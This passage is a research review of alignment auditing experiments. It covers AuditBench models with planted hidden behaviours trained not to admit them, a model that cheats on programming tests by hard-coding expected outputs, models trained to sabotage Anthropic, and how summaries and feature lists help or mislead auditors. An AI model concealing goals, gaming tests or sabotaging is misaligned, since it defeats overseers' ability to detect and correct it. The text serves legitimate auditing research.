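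Combining reports still wastes some correct findings. If ten agents each have a 13% chance of finding a hidden goal, and succeed independently, at least one will find it 75% of the time. If Anthropic's outer process combined about ten investigations, as Egler and colleagues did, its 42% success rate would be well below that. Either the agents tended to fail together, or the process often failed to select a correct answer that was in one of the reports. Trusting only findings that at least two agents share would not solve this, because the right answer would appear in two or more reports just 38% of the time.

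### False leads from earlier findings

*AuditBench* contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for one country's interests. The researchers also trained the models not to admit these behaviours. An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model.

In another version, the investigator could also read summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations from an earlier automatic audit and request full transcripts. Its success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue suspicions from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that other investigators almost never had. Most of the audit's conversations were about opportunities for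 sabotage, which had little to do with the planted behaviours.

The average hides large differences between models. With the summaries, investigators recognized models that defer to users even when the users are wrong in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without them. For models that withhold information to protect animals, the number of correct identifications fell from 60 to 37. The summaries helped investigators with what the earlier audit had covered but distracted them from everything else, much as Siddique expects an AI draft to narrow an engineer's search for hazards.

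Investigators sometimes misread accurate summaries. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the summaries described this, but investigators mistook it for flattery.

The scoring in *AuditBench* also allows many false positives. Each investigator submits up to ten guesses and succeeds if one is right, so a successful list can contain nine wrong ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that some guesses scored as wrong could be real quirks that nobody planted. But an overview that merged the lists would consist mostly of doubtful claims, and the reader would have to investigate each one again.

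*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested whether summaries help models find faults in the tasks that researchers use to evaluate AI agents. Gemini 3.0 Flash found 66.7% of the known faults when it had summaries of what an agent had done on each task, compared with 45.8% without them. It also reported slightly fewer faults overall (105 instead of 114). Some other models gained nothing or did slightly worse. On a second set of tasks, the auditing models received the agents' full programs, which helped more than the summaries had. Because the tasks also differed, this is only weak evidence that full records are better than summaries. There is also little evidence about false alarms, since experts had corrected only 17 of the 50 tasks in the first set.

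Human involvement may reduce false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This task was easier because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their actions. Two harmless models are also far too few to measure the false alarm rate, since an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

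### Feature descriptions as evidence in an audit

*AuditBench* also tested whether feature descriptions help an audit. One model had a planted scepticism about laws on AI. In one version of this model, investigators who could only chat with it found the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts. With a list of active features, including some for AI governance and regulation, they found it in 8 of 16.

Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test results. Its feature list included a closely related entry, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the investigators responded with general questions about puzzles and code and didn't test for the cheating. On average across all the models, such lists helped little.

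Sheshadri and colleagues also told a judge model what the planted behaviour was and had it check whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify that behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the investigations. It is much easier to recognize that a feature fits a known behaviour than to work out from a long list of features which behaviour to look for.
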